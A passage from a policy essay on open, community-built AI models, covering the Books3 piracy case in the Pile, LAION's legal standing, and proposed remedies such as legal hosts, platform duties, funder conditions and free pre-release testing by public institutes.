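LAION handled this better than 300 unregistered volunteers could have, because it is a registered association in Germany. Child-protection organisations had somebody to work with, and the same people were still there eight months later to publish a corrected version. Registration also made LAION easier to sue. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued it in Hamburg for copying a picture while building a dataset. LAION won in 2024 under an exception for scientific research, and again on appeal in 2025.

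### Pirated books in the Pile

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser collected about 197,000 books from a pirate library into a dataset called Books3, to give open developers something like the books used to train GPT-3. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile and described it in the accompanying paper, but few book authors noticed for more than two years.

In summer 2023, about two and a half years after the Pile came out, the website The Eye stopped hosting Books3 in response to a demand from the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that acts for publishers and authors. Hugging Face disabled its copy later that year. Meanwhile, Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* identified the books in the collection and published a search tool so that authors could look for their own.

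By then the books had spread widely, and people could still find them through file-sharing networks. An American judge later found that Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021. A group of authors led by the politician Mike Huckabee sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg in October 2023, but soon dropped EleutherAI from the case. EleutherAI released a replacement, the openly licensed Common Pile, in 2025.

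In both cases, outsiders found the problem because the data was public. Authors learned about Books3 from a dataset that its makers had documented, while companies that kept their data secret were harder to accuse. This gives developers a reason to keep their data secret, since a group that describes its data honestly is easier to sue. The EU's requirement for a training-data summary reduces this disadvantage a little by making every provider disclose something.

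### Four proposed remedies

The most useful remedy is probably a legal host, an existing non-profit that takes a project under its name. Open-source software projects have used such hosts for many years. The hosts sign contracts, hold money and trademarks, and usually keep a share of donations to cover their costs. A host for the 300 volunteers could replace the student as the provider, buy insurance and control the Hugging Face account. Marin already has something similar in Open Athena, and EleutherAI and LAION became organisations themselves.

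A host will want some control in return, and may refuse the projects that most need supervision. It also brings the project under one country's law, including its sanctions. It can't help with a model that somebody else modifies and uploads under a pseudonym.

Duties on hosting platforms would reach more community-built models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. This works for abuse images and pirated books, but not for most models without safeguards, because they are legal. Lawmakers could ask platforms to require a working contact for each popular model, record which models descend from which, and warn people who downloaded a model that later proved faulty. Hugging Face's 200 most popular models account for about half of its downloads, so even a rule limited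 to popular models would cover a lot of use.

It would miss most deliberate misuse, which needs only one obscure file. Stricter duties could also lead a platform to delete anything doubtful, and a small community has little chance of winning an appeal against the site that gives it most of its audience. But a platform can at least warn people who still have a copy, which LAION had no easy way to do.

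Public funders can also influence projects before release, since nearly all large ones need a sponsor. BigScience accepted a committee that could veto how it used the Jean Zay supercomputer. A public funder could require a named contact, a search for illegal material in the data and approval from two people before release. It could also set aside computing time for corrections, which would fill one of the clearest gaps in the invented case. California's SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might attach conditions like these. But someone who fine-tunes a finished model for a few hundred dollars doesn't need a grant, so funding conditions would mostly improve the behaviour of groups that are already fairly careful.

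Communities could also have seats on the bodies where officials and companies write the standards. The AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial members and one for the rest. Uuk reports that the non-commercial co-chair comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation. That is useful, but somebody who has tried to run a model release with volunteers might have asked the Commission what happens when a collaboration has no coordinator, or whether work released under an Apache licence still counts as research. The public consultation on the guidelines lasted one month, which is short for people who do this work in the evenings, so a seat would probably need to come with a salary.

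### Would only companies be left?

Critics usually object to all such rules because big companies can afford to comply and volunteers can't. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, argues from the right that large AI companies want federal regulation partly to limit open-source competitors. Scott, from the left, makes the related complaint that the companies building the most advanced systems could end up defining the dangers and writing the rules.

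Current rules place a modest direct burden on communities. An open-source provider in the EU needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. EleutherAI and Marin already publish far more than that about their data, and a project that can't summarise its training data has a problem regardless of the law. California's rules don't apply to any of these groups. Uncertainty about the rules is probably a greater burden. A company can pay a lawyer to decide whether its release counts as a commercial activity, but a student who reads the same guidelines may decide not to coordinate anything.

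The objection becomes much stronger above 10²⁵ operations. Marin grew to ten employees for its latest model, and if the next one exceeded that threshold, a few of them would have to spend much of their time on risk assessments, security and incident reports. A revenue exemption like California's would spare them this work but leave a capable model untested. It would be better for public institutes to run the tests free of charge for non-profits. AISI and CAISI already test open models after release, so they have the staff and methods, and testing a model like Marin's a few weeks earlier would require few extra resources. Marin would then have to wait for the results and decide beforehand which results would lead it to withhold the weights.
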